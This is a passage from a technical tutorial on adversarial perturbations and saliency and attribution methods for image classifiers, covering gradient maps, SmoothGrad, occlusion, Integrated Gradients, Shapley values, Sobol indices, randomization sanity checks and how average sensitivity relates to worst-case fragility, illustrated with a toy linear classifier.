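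Interference between overlapping features would explain perturbations that resemble nothing in the target class. It is also compatible with both of Nakkiran's findings, because copies of the classifier would share a perturbation when the data led them to arrange their features similarly, and not otherwise. Transfer alone therefore cannot distinguish interference from the explanation based on useful features. To do that, an investigator would have to change how much the features overlap while keeping the data the same. Interference cannot be the whole cause, because the toy classifier has no hidden layer and a change of 20 grey levels still flips its answer.

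### What an investigator may infer

A successful perturbation proves that the classifier gets one picture wrong, and its size is an upper limit on the original picture's distance from the decision boundary. In the toy classifier, a perturbation found by the fast gradient sign method would also reveal the sign of every weight. In a neural network, the parts of the picture that the perturbation changes depend partly on the search method.

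Where a perturbation falls depends partly on the search that found it, so a perturbation on the background is poor evidence that the classifier relies on the background. In *Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, Elliott, Law and Russell (2019) point out that a small change can grow from layer to layer in a deep network, and that searches exploit this growth. Their search therefore penalises changes in several inner layers as well as in the pixels, and the perturbations it finds tend to lie on the object rather than the background. To measure this, they drew a box around the largest connected area of strong change in each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures. With a threshold chosen to suit each method, the box missed the main object 46% to 48% of the time for their search, compared with 57% to 66% for DeepFool.

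A tester can check with little effort whether a perturbation exploits a plain error in the classifier by applying the random flips, crops and small rotations used in training to the perturbed image. Crawford and colleagues found that ordinary perturbations with a budget of 16 grey levels still produced the target class 95.1% of the time after such changes. Perturbations built not to transfer did so only 3.9% of the time, and in 85.7% of cases the classifier returned to the original class. The check works only if training included changes of this kind.

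Many perturbations together can show how often the classifier fails at a given budget, which classes it confuses, and whether the failures share a cause. Jetley and colleagues stacked DeepFool perturbations for many pictures and extracted the main directions they had in common. The classifier also used these directions for its correct answers. An investigator with the training set can also repeat the relabelling experiment, which requires perturbing every training picture and training one new network. If the new network's accuracy on normal pictures is well above chance, the perturbations contain features of the data. Accuracy at or below chance suggests plain errors, although the perturbations might also contain features too weak for the new network to learn.

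If a perturbation also fools copies of the classifier trained from new random starts, the cause is probably the data or the training method, and retraining the same way is unlikely to remove the weakness. The owner would need different data or adversarial training. Transfer to the copies does not show which feature the perturbation exploits, or whether that feature is spurious, like the ink around skin lesions. An investigator has to look for that in the training pictures. If the perturbation fools none of several copies, retraining with a new seed will probably remove the weakness, but the new network is likely to have its own errors around other pictures, so the tester has to search again.

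## Measuring which parts of the input the output depends on

Testers use sensitivity analysis to find out what the classifier relies on, because the position of an adversarial perturbation is a poor guide to this. A local analysis makes small changes to pixels or regions of one picture and helps to explain the classifier's output for that picture. A global analysis covers a whole distribution of pictures and describes the classifier's general behaviour. In *Robust Explainability*, Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021) consider global analysis more useful to the engineers who build the classifier.

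Most methods for images are local, and testers usually average local results to get a global one. Averaging pixel by pixel makes sense only if the pictures are aligned, as centred digits and some medical scans are. In ordinary photographs a dog's ear can be anywhere, so it is better to average the results for a named part, for example by covering the background in each picture and recording the mean drop in score.

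### Gradients, plain and averaged

The input gradient ∇ₓS_c(x) is the local measurement that needs the least compute, a single backward pass. Testers usually discard its signs when drawing it as a saliency map. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found in *SmoothGrad* that this gave clearer maps for photographs, perhaps because a dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark one have gradients of opposite sign. They also cap the highest 1% of values, because a few extreme pixels can otherwise make the rest of the map almost black.

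Gradient maps of neural networks tend to look like scattered dots. Smilkov and colleagues moved one picture by an invisible amount and watched the gradient at a single pixel. It fluctuated sharply along the way, although the classification stayed correct throughout. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over n noisy copies of the picture:

M_c(x) = (1/n) Σ_k ∇ₓS_c(x + η_k)

Each η_k is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. "SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" reports that the maps, judged by eye, looked best when σ was 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values and changed little beyond 50 copies, so a map takes about 50 backward passes. A σ of that size is typically 25 to 51 grey levels per pixel, several times the usual limit on adversarial perturbations, so SmoothGrad describes a much wider neighbourhood of the image than the gradient does.

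Gradients can also miss a feature that strongly affects the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, and a tester would conclude from this that x has no effect.

### Hiding parts of the picture

Occlusion takes a larger step. The tester replaces one region with a plain fill and records the drop:

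S_c(x) − S_c(x with region i replaced)

This needs no gradients, only one query for the original picture and one for each region. An 11 by 11 grid takes 122 queries.

Occlusion is limited because it changes only one region at a time. Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, point out that hiding one eye in a face may hardly lower the score, while hiding two parts together lowers it a lot. If the score is 1 when at least one of two eyes is visible and 0 when neither is, occlusion gives each eye a value of zero. Testing every pair of regions on the 11 by 11 grid would take another 7,260 queries, and testing every combination is impossible.

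### Integrated Gradients and Shapley values

Two popular methods compare the picture x with a baseline x′, which stands for the absence of any content, and divide the difference in output among the pixels. Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, averages the gradient along the straight line from x′ to x:

IG_i(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

A computer approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points, each requiring one backward pass. For the function that levels off, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the whole change in output. In general, the values for all the pixels add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

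Shapley values come from game theory. Starting from the baseline, the tester restores the features one at a time in some order and records how much the output changes as each one goes in. A feature's Shapley value is its average change over all d! possible orders:

φᵢ = (1/d!) Σ_orders [ v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P) ]

P is the set of features restored before i, and v(P) is the output when only those are present. Each of the two eyes gets ½, because whichever is restored first raises the score from 0 to 1. SHAP is the best-known family of methods for estimating these Shapley values. Ten features can be restored in about 3.6 million orders, so for images, software samples the combinations and hides pixels in groups. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) had to do the same in their experiments for *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*.

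Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can disagree even on a simple function. If the output is the smaller of x₁ and x₂, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3), Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output to x₁, while the Shapley values are ½ each. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these two results somewhat subjective, though they favour Integrated Gradients, their own method, on other grounds.

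### Shares of the variance

Sobol indices measure how much of the output's variance each input accounts for when all the inputs vary at random. There are two for each input Xᵢ:

Sᵢ = Var( E[f | Xᵢ] ) / Var(f)

S_Tᵢ = E[ Var(f | all inputs except Xᵢ) ] / Var(f)

The first-order index Sᵢ is the share of the output's variance that Xᵢ explains by itself. The total index S_Tᵢ also includes every interaction that involves Xᵢ. If each of the two eyes is hidden at random half the time, each has a first-order index of 1/3 and a total index of 2/3. The difference of 1/3 is the share of the variance that comes from the interaction between the eyes, which occlusion did not detect.

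Fel and colleagues apply this to a single picture as follows.

1. Divide the picture into an 11 by 11 grid, so that d = 121.
2. Draw two sets of N = 32 random masks, A and B. Each mask gives every region a strength between 0 and 1, where 0 replaces the region with a plain fill and values in between blend the two.
3. For each region i, make a third set, C⁽ⁱ⁾, by copying A and taking only the strengths of region i from B.
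4. Run the classifier on all the masked pictures.
5. Estimate the total index of region i as (1/2N) Σ_j (f(A_j) − f(C⁽ⁱ⁾_j))², divided by the variance of the outputs for A.

This takes N(d + 2) = 3,936 queries. On one graphics card it took 6.4 seconds per picture, compared with 0.03 seconds for a gradient map. The index has no sign, so it does not show whether a region supports the class or counts against it. Fel and colleagues offer a variant that takes the sign from occlusion.

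This use of Sobol indices is local because only the masks vary and the picture stays the same, although Sobol indices are often called a global method. A global version would vary the pixel values the way they vary across a collection of pictures. However, the standard formulas assume that the inputs vary independently, and neighbouring pixels in photographs do not.

To compare methods, Fel and colleagues removed pixels from 2,000 ImageNet pictures, starting with those each method ranked most important, and averaged the class's score over the removal. A lower average means the score fell faster. For one network, the average was 0.235 for random order, 0.174 for the plain gradient, 0.123 for Integrated Gradients and 0.121 for Sobol indices. Occlusion gave 0.350, far worse than random. The paper describes occlusion as labelling each region with the score that remains after hiding it. That would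 rank the most important regions last, so the 0.350 may reflect a reversed ranking rather than a bad method.

### No part of the toy's picture stands out

On the toy classifier, all of these methods give uniform results across the pixels. The gradient is +0.05 or −0.05 at each pixel, so a map of its absolute values is uniform. SmoothGrad gives the same map because the gradient is also w for every noisy copy of the image.

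Blanking one pixel changes the score by at most 0.05, and by that much only if the pixel changes from black to white or from white to black. A 7 by 7 patch has 49 pixels, so blanking it can change the score by at most 49 × 0.05 = 2.45, and by less if its weights have mixed signs. On the grey test picture, each pixel can change by only half the full range, so the limits are 0.025 per pixel and 1.225 per patch. The picture's score is +3, so blanking a 7 by 7 patch can't change its classification.

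For the Sobol indices, suppose the pixels vary independently with equal variance V. Each pixel contributes 0.05² V to the variance of the score, and the total is 784 times that, so each index is 1/784, or about 0.13%. The pixels don't interact in a weighted sum, so the first-order and total indices are equal. A 7 by 7 patch accounts for one sixteenth of the variance.

All of these numbers are correct, but a tester could easily conclude from them, wrongly, that the classifier is stable. Changing every pixel by 20 grey levels in the right direction flips the answer. The map does not show this because drawing software scales each map to its own largest value, so weights ten times larger would produce the same uniform square. The sum of the gradient's absolute values, 39.2, does show the fragility in this example, although gradient size is a less reliable sign of fragility in a neural network.

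### Choices that change the result

A tester can take the sensitivity of the raw score or of the probability. The gradient of the probability is

∇P_c = P_c · ( ∇S_c − Σ_k P_k ∇S_k )

so it measures what favours class c over its rivals. Fur may raise the scores of "cat" and "dog" equally, in which case it appears in a map of the cat score and largely vanishes from a map of the cat probability. The probability gradient also shrinks towards zero when the classifier is nearly certain. A tester who wants to know why the answer was "cat" and not "dog" can use the difference between the two scores.

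The choice of baseline can completely change the result. For a linear classifier, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values all give pixel i the same value, wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), if they use the same baseline or fill. Suppose half of the toy classifier's weights are positive and half negative, and every pixel of the test picture is 0.5. The table gives the values for four baselines.

| Baseline | Each pixel with weight +0.05 | Each pixel with weight −0.05 | Sum over all pixels |
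|---|---|---|---|
| All black | +0.025 | −0.025 | 0 |
| All white | −0.025 | +0.025 | 0 |
| All mid-grey | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Boundary picture from the fast gradient sign method | +0.0038 | +0.0038 | +3 |

Changing the baseline from black to white reverses every sign. Sundararajan and colleagues advise checking that the classifier's output for the baseline is close to zero, and report that a black image meets this condition for image networks. In this version of the toy, the black, white and grey pictures all score +3, so none of them is neutral. A black baseline also gives zero to every black pixel, however the classifier uses it, so, as Smilkov and colleagues note, the resulting map can never highlight a black ball on a white background.

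Hiding a region raises the same problem. A black square adds a shape to the picture, and the score may fall only because the training data contained no such pictures. Blurring the region, or filling it with content that fits its surroundings, keeps the picture more natural, but a blurred patch may still hold enough colour to identify the object. Repeating the test with two or three fills takes little compute, and the finding that a region matters is more reliable if it holds under all of them.

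The size of the regions also matters. Changing a single pixel in a large photograph seldom has much effect, while large regions mix the object with its background. Fel and colleagues interpolate their 121 values across the whole picture, so the map looks much more detailed than the measurements it is based on.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey these methods and trace many of the disagreements between them to five choices: what counts as the absence of a feature, the reference input, the path from the reference to the actual input, the distribution of perturbations, and the rule for passing credit back through the network. To compute Shapley values, for example, one can fill in the absent features with values drawn from a reference distribution regardless of the rest of the image, or with values that are likely given the visible part. The two versions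 are guaranteed to agree only when the features are independent. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They propose that every study state its choices along with its heat map, which is hard to interpret without them.

### Randomization checks

A saliency map can look convincing without depending on the classifier. An edge detector outlines the objects in a photograph without using any network, and its output looks much like some saliency maps. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues therefore proposed two checks in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018).

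- Randomize the weights. The tester replaces the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back to the input, and computes the map again at each stage.
- Randomize the labels. The tester trains the same design of network on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them, then compares its maps with those of the properly trained network.

If the map hardly changes, it cannot help explain what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues measured the change using rank correlations, calculated with and without the signs of the map's values, and two measures of visual similarity.

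Plain gradients passed the test, as did Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to make a coarse map of regions. Guided Backpropagation failed because its maps stayed the same even when every layer was random. It computes a gradient but discards negative values at each unit during the backward pass, which gives sharp, attractive pictures.

With Integrated Gradients, and with the simpler product of gradient and input, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, but the signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost at once. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, trace the surviving outline to the multiplication by the input, which copies the structure of the picture into the map. On a handwritten digit with a black baseline, the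 background gets an attribution of exactly zero whatever the weights are, so the digit's shape always shows.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that the outcome of these checks depends on the task. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a trained network and a random one may both respond to it, and a good method would then give similar maps for both. Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which the correct map is known. In one, each image showed two ImageNet objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the object from one group of classes determined the label. Both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the correct object for the trained network and both objects for the random one. On these tasks, the check gives no reason to prefer one method to the other. The evidence is mainly example maps, so it is unclear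 how often this holds.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the checks to rank methods. They prove that a map of random noise gets an almost ideal result on one of the visual similarity measures, because two unrelated noise maps have no covariance. Gradient maps are noisy, which helps them pass. Randomizing only the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of lake or grass, no faithful map should highlight that patch before or after the randomization. In networks with skip connections, which carry signals around a layer, randomizing one layer left the class scores clearly correlated with the old ones, so a faithful map should not change much either.

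Binder and colleagues also replaced regions of the picture with blurred versions, in order of importance. Guided Backpropagation predicted the effect on the output substantially better than the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients, although it fails the randomization checks. Their argument about intact lower layers does not explain why Guided Backpropagation's maps also change little when the whole network is randomized. The method seems to find areas with strong visible structure, which are often the areas that matter, without showing what a particular network learned about them.

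Researchers still run the weight check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it layer by layer to a network that processes an image as patches, and reports low similarity between the maps before and after randomization. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites Binder and colleagues and uses the check only as a complementary diagnostic. Randomizing the last three layers of an ImageNet network left the maps of one method, SplitLRP, almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of about 1.00. The check is most useful for rejecting a method whose maps barely change when every layer is randomized on the tester's own task. Passing the check is only weak evidence in a method's favor, because noise also passes.

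### Small perturbations that redraw the map

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) turned the search for adversarial perturbations against the map instead of the classification. With I(x) for the map and D for a measure of the difference between two maps, they looked for the δ that maximises

D( I(x), I(x + δ) ), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and the predicted label unchanged

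Ghorbani and colleagues tried three versions of D. One lowered the importance of the pixels that initially ranked highest, another moved the map's centre of mass as far as possible, and the third concentrated importance in a region they chose. Each search took up to 300 small gradient steps. In networks whose units replace negative numbers with zero, the gradient is constant between kinks, so the search has no direction to follow. They therefore replaced these units with smooth ones during the search, then used the resulting pictures on the original network.

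The tests used 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs. With changes of at most 8 grey levels per pixel, the searches could shift the map's important region to parts of the picture that a person would consider irrelevant, while the label stayed the same and the confidence barely changed. In a photograph of a truck, the important region moved to a cloud above the truck. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of three methods to manipulate, but the attack worked on it too. Similar perturbations also changed the training images that influence functions ranked as most important. At 8 grey levels, only two of the original top five remained on average.

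Random noise alone disturbed the maps. When each pixel's value was randomly raised or lowered by 8 levels, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000. About 2% would stay there by chance in a 224-by-224-pixel image, so the maps kept some of their content, and Ghorbani and colleagues found that their overall shape changed little. The ranking of individual pixels is therefore unreliable, but the broad region that a map highlights is more stable when nobody is attacking the map.

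A perturbation can change the gradient map because the classifier's score has curvature. A perturbation δ changes the gradient by approximately Hδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the score. The toy classifier has no curvature, so no perturbation can change its gradient map, even though its classification is easy to flip. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, Ghorbani and colleagues found that the direction that changes the map fastest was nearly perpendicular to the direction that changes the score fastest. High robust accuracy therefore does not guarantee stable maps.

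Ghorbani and colleagues stress that the methods are not broken. The gradient changes when the picture is perturbed because the network's behaviour changes, and it correctly describes the network at the perturbed picture. This is a sound defence of the gradient as a local measurement, but it does not justify using the map as a lasting account of why the picture got its label.

### A theorem about complete and linear methods

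A tester may want to know whether slightly brightening a certain pixel would raise or lower the score. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that a large family of methods, all those that satisfy two axioms, cannot guarantee a better answer than random guessing.

- Completeness: the values for all the features add up to the output for this picture minus the average output over the baseline.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the value it would get if its own function were the whole model.

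The theorem states that, for any two ways the output might respond to small changes in one feature, some network that responds the first way has the same attribution for that feature as some network that responds the second way. Whatever rule the tester uses to tell the two cases apart from the attributions, its guaranteed rates of correct answers for the two cases therefore add up to no more than 100%, which a coin toss also achieves.

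A classifier with a single pixel shows how an attribution can differ from the local sensitivity. If the pixel's brightness is 0.8 and the baseline is 0, completeness requires the attribution to equal f(0.8) − f(0), whatever values f takes in between. Three functions with f(0) = 0 and f(0.8) = 1 therefore all give an attribution of +1, but they can behave differently near 0.8. The first rises steadily and is still rising at 0.8, the second climbs to 1.2 at 0.6 and is falling at 0.8, and the third reaches 1 at 0.5 and stays there. A function that starts at 1, dips and climbs steeply back to 1 at 0.8 has an attribution of zero, although it is highly sensitive at that point. By linearity, the same construction works inside a model with many pixels.

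Integrated Gradients and SHAP satisfy both axioms. The plain gradient is not complete, because its entries do not add up to the difference between the network's output for the picture and its output for any baseline. It depends only on how the network behaves for inputs very close to the picture. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it correctly identifies whether a feature matters for small enough changes. For larger changes it too can fail, as in the example of the function that levels off.

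The theorem assumes that the family of possible models includes functions with a few bends, as neural networks do, and that the baseline extends beyond the neighbourhood in question. It does not apply to models known to be linear, such as the toy classifier, whose weights all these methods recover. Sarpong and Commey summarise it as showing that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once, a broader claim than Bilodeau and colleagues proved.

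A worst-case theorem doesn't show how well the methods work on typical trained networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks for each of eight datasets. They tested whether the methods could predict if raising a feature would raise the output, and if changing it would have an unusually large effect. They checked the predictions by changing the feature by up to 10% of its range. On MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing pictures and CIFAR-10, Integrated Gradients, SHAP, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad were all close to random guessing. On tabular datasets with fewer features, the gradient and SmoothGrad sometimes did much better.

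The image results concern ten randomly chosen pixels per picture, and a single pixel usually has so little effect that the direction of the effect is hard to predict and of little interest. The results are good evidence against reading single pixels from a map, but they do not show that maps miss a large object or a stamp in the corner. Researchers test for that by deliberately planting such faults.

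### Asking the classifier directly

The remedy that Bilodeau and colleagues propose is to define the question precisely and then query the model many times. To find out whether a feature matters, the tester sets it to n random values within a distance δ and checks whether the output ever moves by more than ε. If the feature has no effect, this test never raises a false alarm. If the feature does have such an effect, and the output cannot change faster than L per unit of the feature, the chance of detecting it is at least

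1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

If L = 1, the feature changes by 5% (δ) and the effect on the output is 1% (ε), then 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.4, and five queries detect the effect at least 92% of the time. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection rate above 90% requires roughly 20,000 queries.

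For a photograph with 150,528 values, the tester has to narrow the question. A tester can replace all the surgical ink around a skin lesion with matching skin, rather than vary each ink pixel independently, and see whether the diagnosis changes. This takes two queries per picture, and repeating it on 200 pictures gives the share of diagnoses that depend on the ink. The tester has to suspect the ink first, for example because a saliency map highlights it.

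## How average sensitivity relates to worst-case fragility

A saliency map and a search for adversarial perturbations can start from the same gradient and give opposite impressions of how fragile a classifier is. On the toy classifier, every pixel has a tiny effect and none stands out, but changing all of them by 20 grey levels flips the answer because the effects add up.

### From the gradient to the worst case

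Let g be the gradient of the score at a picture x. A small perturbation δ changes the score by about g · δ, so the largest change within a budget ε is about

max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} g · δ = ε · max_{‖u‖ ≤ 1} g · u = ε ‖g‖*

Here ‖g‖* is the dual norm of the gradient g, the largest value of g · u over all vectors u of size at most 1. We measure the size of u with the same norm that limits the perturbation, so each choice of norm has its own dual norm.

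If the limit applies to each pixel separately, every entry of u can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, so each term g_i u_i in the sum g · u can contribute at most |g_i|. Changing one pixel doesn't restrict the others, so all the terms can reach their maximum together, and the dual norm is the sum of the absolute gradients, Σ|g_i|. A Euclidean limit applies to all the pixels jointly. The best u then points along g, and the dual norm is the Euclidean length of g. If the limit is on the sum of all absolute changes, the best u changes only the pixel with the largest absolute gradient.

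| Limit on the perturbation | Dual norm of the gradient | Value for the toy classifier | Budget that takes the score from +3 to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change to any pixel | Sum of absolute values | 39.2 | 0.0765 |
| Euclidean length | Euclidean length | 1.4 | 2.14 |
| Sum of absolute changes | Largest absolute value | 0.05 | 60 |

No single pixel can change by 60, but 120 pixels can change by 0.5 each, which has the same effect on the score.

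The size of the gradient means little on its own. Multiplying the toy's weights and its constant by ten makes every norm of the gradient ten times larger, but the score also rises from 3 to 30 and the boundary stays where it was. A tester should therefore divide the winning class's lead by the dual norm. For a winning class a, the estimated distance to the boundary is

min_{k≠a} (S_a − S_k) / ‖∇S_a − ∇S_k‖*

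DeepFool computes this estimate in its first round. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (Etmann, Lunz and colleagues, 2019) compared the Euclidean version with the distances that Carlini and Wagner's search found for 1,000 pictures. The two correlated strongly on both an MNIST network and an ImageNet network. The estimate needs one gradient per class, or 1,000 backward passes per picture on ImageNet, which is still far less computation than the full search.

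In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) tested this link by training many CIFAR-10 networks of one design with different penalties and kinds of adversarial training. For each network, they measured the sum of absolute loss gradients, averaged over pictures, and the share of pictures whose classification projected gradient descent could flip with a change of 0.5% of the pixel range (1.3 grey levels). When the two measures were plotted against each other, the networks fell close to a single curve, however they had been trained. An average over pictures can therefore track worst-case fragility if the tester first sums the absolute gradients within each picture. The pictures should come from the test set, because the gradients were much larger there than on the training pictures.

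### Random noise and worst-case changes

Random changes to the pixels mostly cancel out. If each of the toy's pixels goes up or down by 0.0765 at random, each one moves the score up or down by 0.0038, and the total has a standard deviation of 28 × 0.0038 = 0.107. The score must fall by 3 to flip the answer, which is 28 standard deviations. That 28 is the square root of 784, the number of pixels. Only one of the 2⁷⁸⁴ possible combinations of increases and decreases brings the score to zero at this size. Even if every pixel turned black or white at random, the answer would flip only about once in 110,000 tries.

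In general, the worst-case change is ε Σ|g_i| and the standard deviation of the random change is ε‖g‖₂. Their ratio is 1 if only one pixel matters and reaches √n if all n pixels matter equally. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* gives an example of a linear classifier in 2,500 dimensions that was at least 15 times as robust to uniform random noise as to adversarial perturbations.

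*Robustness of classifiers* (2016) considers an intermediate case, a search for the worst perturbation within a random subspace of m dimensions. It shows that for linear classifiers the distance to a flip is larger than the true minimum by a factor of about √(n/m). On the toy, a search along combinations of 49 random directions would typically need a Euclidean length of 8.6, four times the minimum of 2.14. A search can therefore be mostly random and still find fairly small perturbations.

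Variance-based sensitivity measures describe how the score responds to random perturbations. If the pixels vary independently with variance V, the variance of the score is about V‖g‖₂², where g is the gradient of the score. Sobol indices divide this variance into shares and discard its size, so multiplying the gradient by ten leaves them unchanged. A tester who reports Sobol indices should therefore also report the total variance, though even the total variance cannot replace the sum of absolute gradients as a measure of worst-case fragility.

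Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, studied how much noise can miss. Their basic theorem concerns a picture at a distance r from a flat decision boundary. A tester draws random perturbations evenly from a ball of radius R around it. The share of them that cross the boundary is at most

½ (1 − r²/R²)^(n/2)

For a fixed ratio of R to r, this share falls exponentially as the number of pixel values n grows. In the toy example, noise drawn from a ball with twice the radius needed for a flip would cause one less than once in 10⁴⁹ tries. Sutton and colleagues prove similar results for boundaries with limited curvature.

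Their experiments used a separate network for each pair of classes in CIFAR-10, a set of clothing pictures and a set of German traffic signs, and two existing ImageNet networks. For every correctly classified picture, they looked along the gradient of the loss for the shortest change that flipped the answer. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations from balls of up to ten times that length. The table shows how many test pictures the gradient flipped and how many of those were also flipped by at least one random perturbation. The first three rows give medians over several pairs of classes.

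| Pictures | Flipped along the gradient | Flipped by noise, 2 times the length | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.96% | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| Clothing | 53.01% | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| Traffic signs | 77.00% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.07% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 94.2% | almost none | almost none | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 97.07% | almost none | almost none | 1.4% |

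Even successful noise was rare. For one picture of a cat, 83 of the 2,000 perturbations at ten times the length changed the answer.

The experiments support the general claim but not the theorem's numbers. If the boundary were flat, 2,000 tries at ten times the length should flip at most about one CIFAR-10 picture in 5,000, given that each picture has 3,072 values, but they flipped two in five. Either the boundaries bend towards the pictures, or the search overestimated the distance to the boundaries because it covered only one direction per picture.

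Sutton and colleagues also conclude that certifying robustness with random noise takes exponentially many samples. That follows if the total length of the noise stays at a fixed multiple of the distance to the decision boundary, but randomized smoothing adds noise to every pixel, so the total length grows with the size of the image. In the earlier check on the toy example, noise with a standard deviation of 1 per pixel had a length of about 28, or 13 times the distance to the boundary. It changed the classification of 1.6% of the noisy copies, which was enough to recover the distance exactly.

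Random noise reveals fragility if typical images lie almost on the decision boundary. Sutton and colleagues constructed two classes that touch, and the share of random perturbations that changed the answer stayed above a fixed level however many dimensions they used. A classifier like that would also make mistakes under ordinary camera noise, so developers would probably notice. A classifier is more dangerous when the gap between its classes is small but still wide enough that random tests don't reveal the problem.

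Training on noisy images did not remove the weakness to adversarial perturbations. When Sutton and colleagues added noise of up to the full pixel range during training, accuracy at telling ships from trucks fell from 95.8% to 74.6%. For seven of the nine class pairs they report, the gradient search could still change the predicted class of more than 90% of the correctly classified test images.

### Why adversarial training changes saliency maps

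Gradient maps of adversarially trained networks usually look better than those of ordinary networks, with fewer stray dots and often a visible outline of the object. Researchers have offered one explanation concerning the map's resemblance to the picture and another concerning its sparsity, meaning that a few pixels hold most of the gradient.

Etmann and colleagues define the alignment between a picture and its gradient map as

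α(x) = |x · g| / ‖g‖₂

The alignment is large when the map resembles the picture. For a linear classifier with two classes and no constant term, the score is w · x and the gradient is w, so the alignment equals the Euclidean distance from the picture to the decision boundary. Making such a classifier more robust necessarily makes its map look more like the picture.

This equality fails when the score includes a constant term b. If half of the toy model's weights are positive, half are negative and every pixel is 0.5, then w · x is zero and the score of 3 comes entirely from b. The alignment is then zero, but the boundary is still 2.14 away.

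Etmann and colleagues tested how far the relation holds in neural networks by training 16 networks on MNIST and a series on ImageNet, using a penalty on the squared length of the loss gradient instead of adversarial training. On ImageNet, the median alignment rose steadily with the median distance to the boundary. On MNIST, it rose and then levelled off. For individual images, the correlation was strong on MNIST, but there was no visible correlation on ImageNet. A clear map of one photograph is therefore not evidence that the photograph is far from the boundary.

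The explanation for sparsity comes from the dual norm. Under a limit on each pixel, adversarial training approximately minimises

L(x) + ε Σ|∂L/∂x_i|

Each unit of gradient adds the same amount to this penalty, so reducing an entry from 0.01 to zero lowers the penalty as much as reducing another from 1.00 to 0.99. Training therefore tends to drop pixels that contribute little, which is why adversarial training removed the toy classifier's small weights. Against a Euclidean budget, it would instead multiply all the weights by one common factor, and the map would look exactly the same as before once rescaled for display.

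Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, proved a version of this for networks with one hidden layer. As the network and training set grow and the perturbation budget shrinks towards zero, adversarial training converges to a classifier with the lowest achievable average loss. Among all such classifiers, this one minimises the average dual norm of the gradient plus a measure of the network's complexity. When the change to each pixel is limited, the dual norm is again the sum of absolute values.

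The theorem covers a good deal less than practice:

- It applies to two classes and one hidden layer, while image classifiers have many of both.
- The training objective is a variant of adversarial training, although it gave similar results in the team's experiments.
- Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, must shrink at the same rate as the budget.
- The data must have a positive density throughout the input region, which photographs do not.

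The theorem does not guarantee sparse gradient maps. A small sum of absolute gradients favours them, but the sum can also be small because every entry is small. Lunk and colleagues therefore measured sparsity in two ways on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. The share of gradient entries below a fixed threshold rose with the perturbation budget used in training, but uniform shrinkage would have the same effect. Hoyer sparsity depends only on the ratio Σ|g_i| / ‖g‖₂, which uniform shrinkage does not change. It also rose with the budget when training limited the change per pixel. Neither weight decay nor adversarial training with a Euclidean budget raised it, as the dual-norm explanation predicts.

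This is also the ratio between the effects of worst-case and random changes, so a sparser map means a smaller gap between the two, at least to first order.

Clearer maps can mislead the people who read them. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) showed 65 graduate students gradient maps from ordinary and adversarially trained networks without revealing which was which. The students rated from 1 to 5 how much each map made them trust the model's classification. The average rating was 2.02 for the ordinary networks and 3.08 for the adversarially trained ones, yet the adversarially trained networks were about ten percentage points less accurate on both image datasets in the study.

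The clearer maps were also hardly more faithful. In a test that removes the highlighted pixels and measures the effect on the classifier, the gradient maps scored 0.20 and 0.23 for the two CIFAR-10 networks and 0.22 and 0.21 for the two clothing networks. Bhusal and colleagues report that adversarial training made maps slightly less stable, as measured by the ratio of the change in the map to the change in the classifier's scores. Part of this may be because a robust network's scores change less, which makes the ratio larger.

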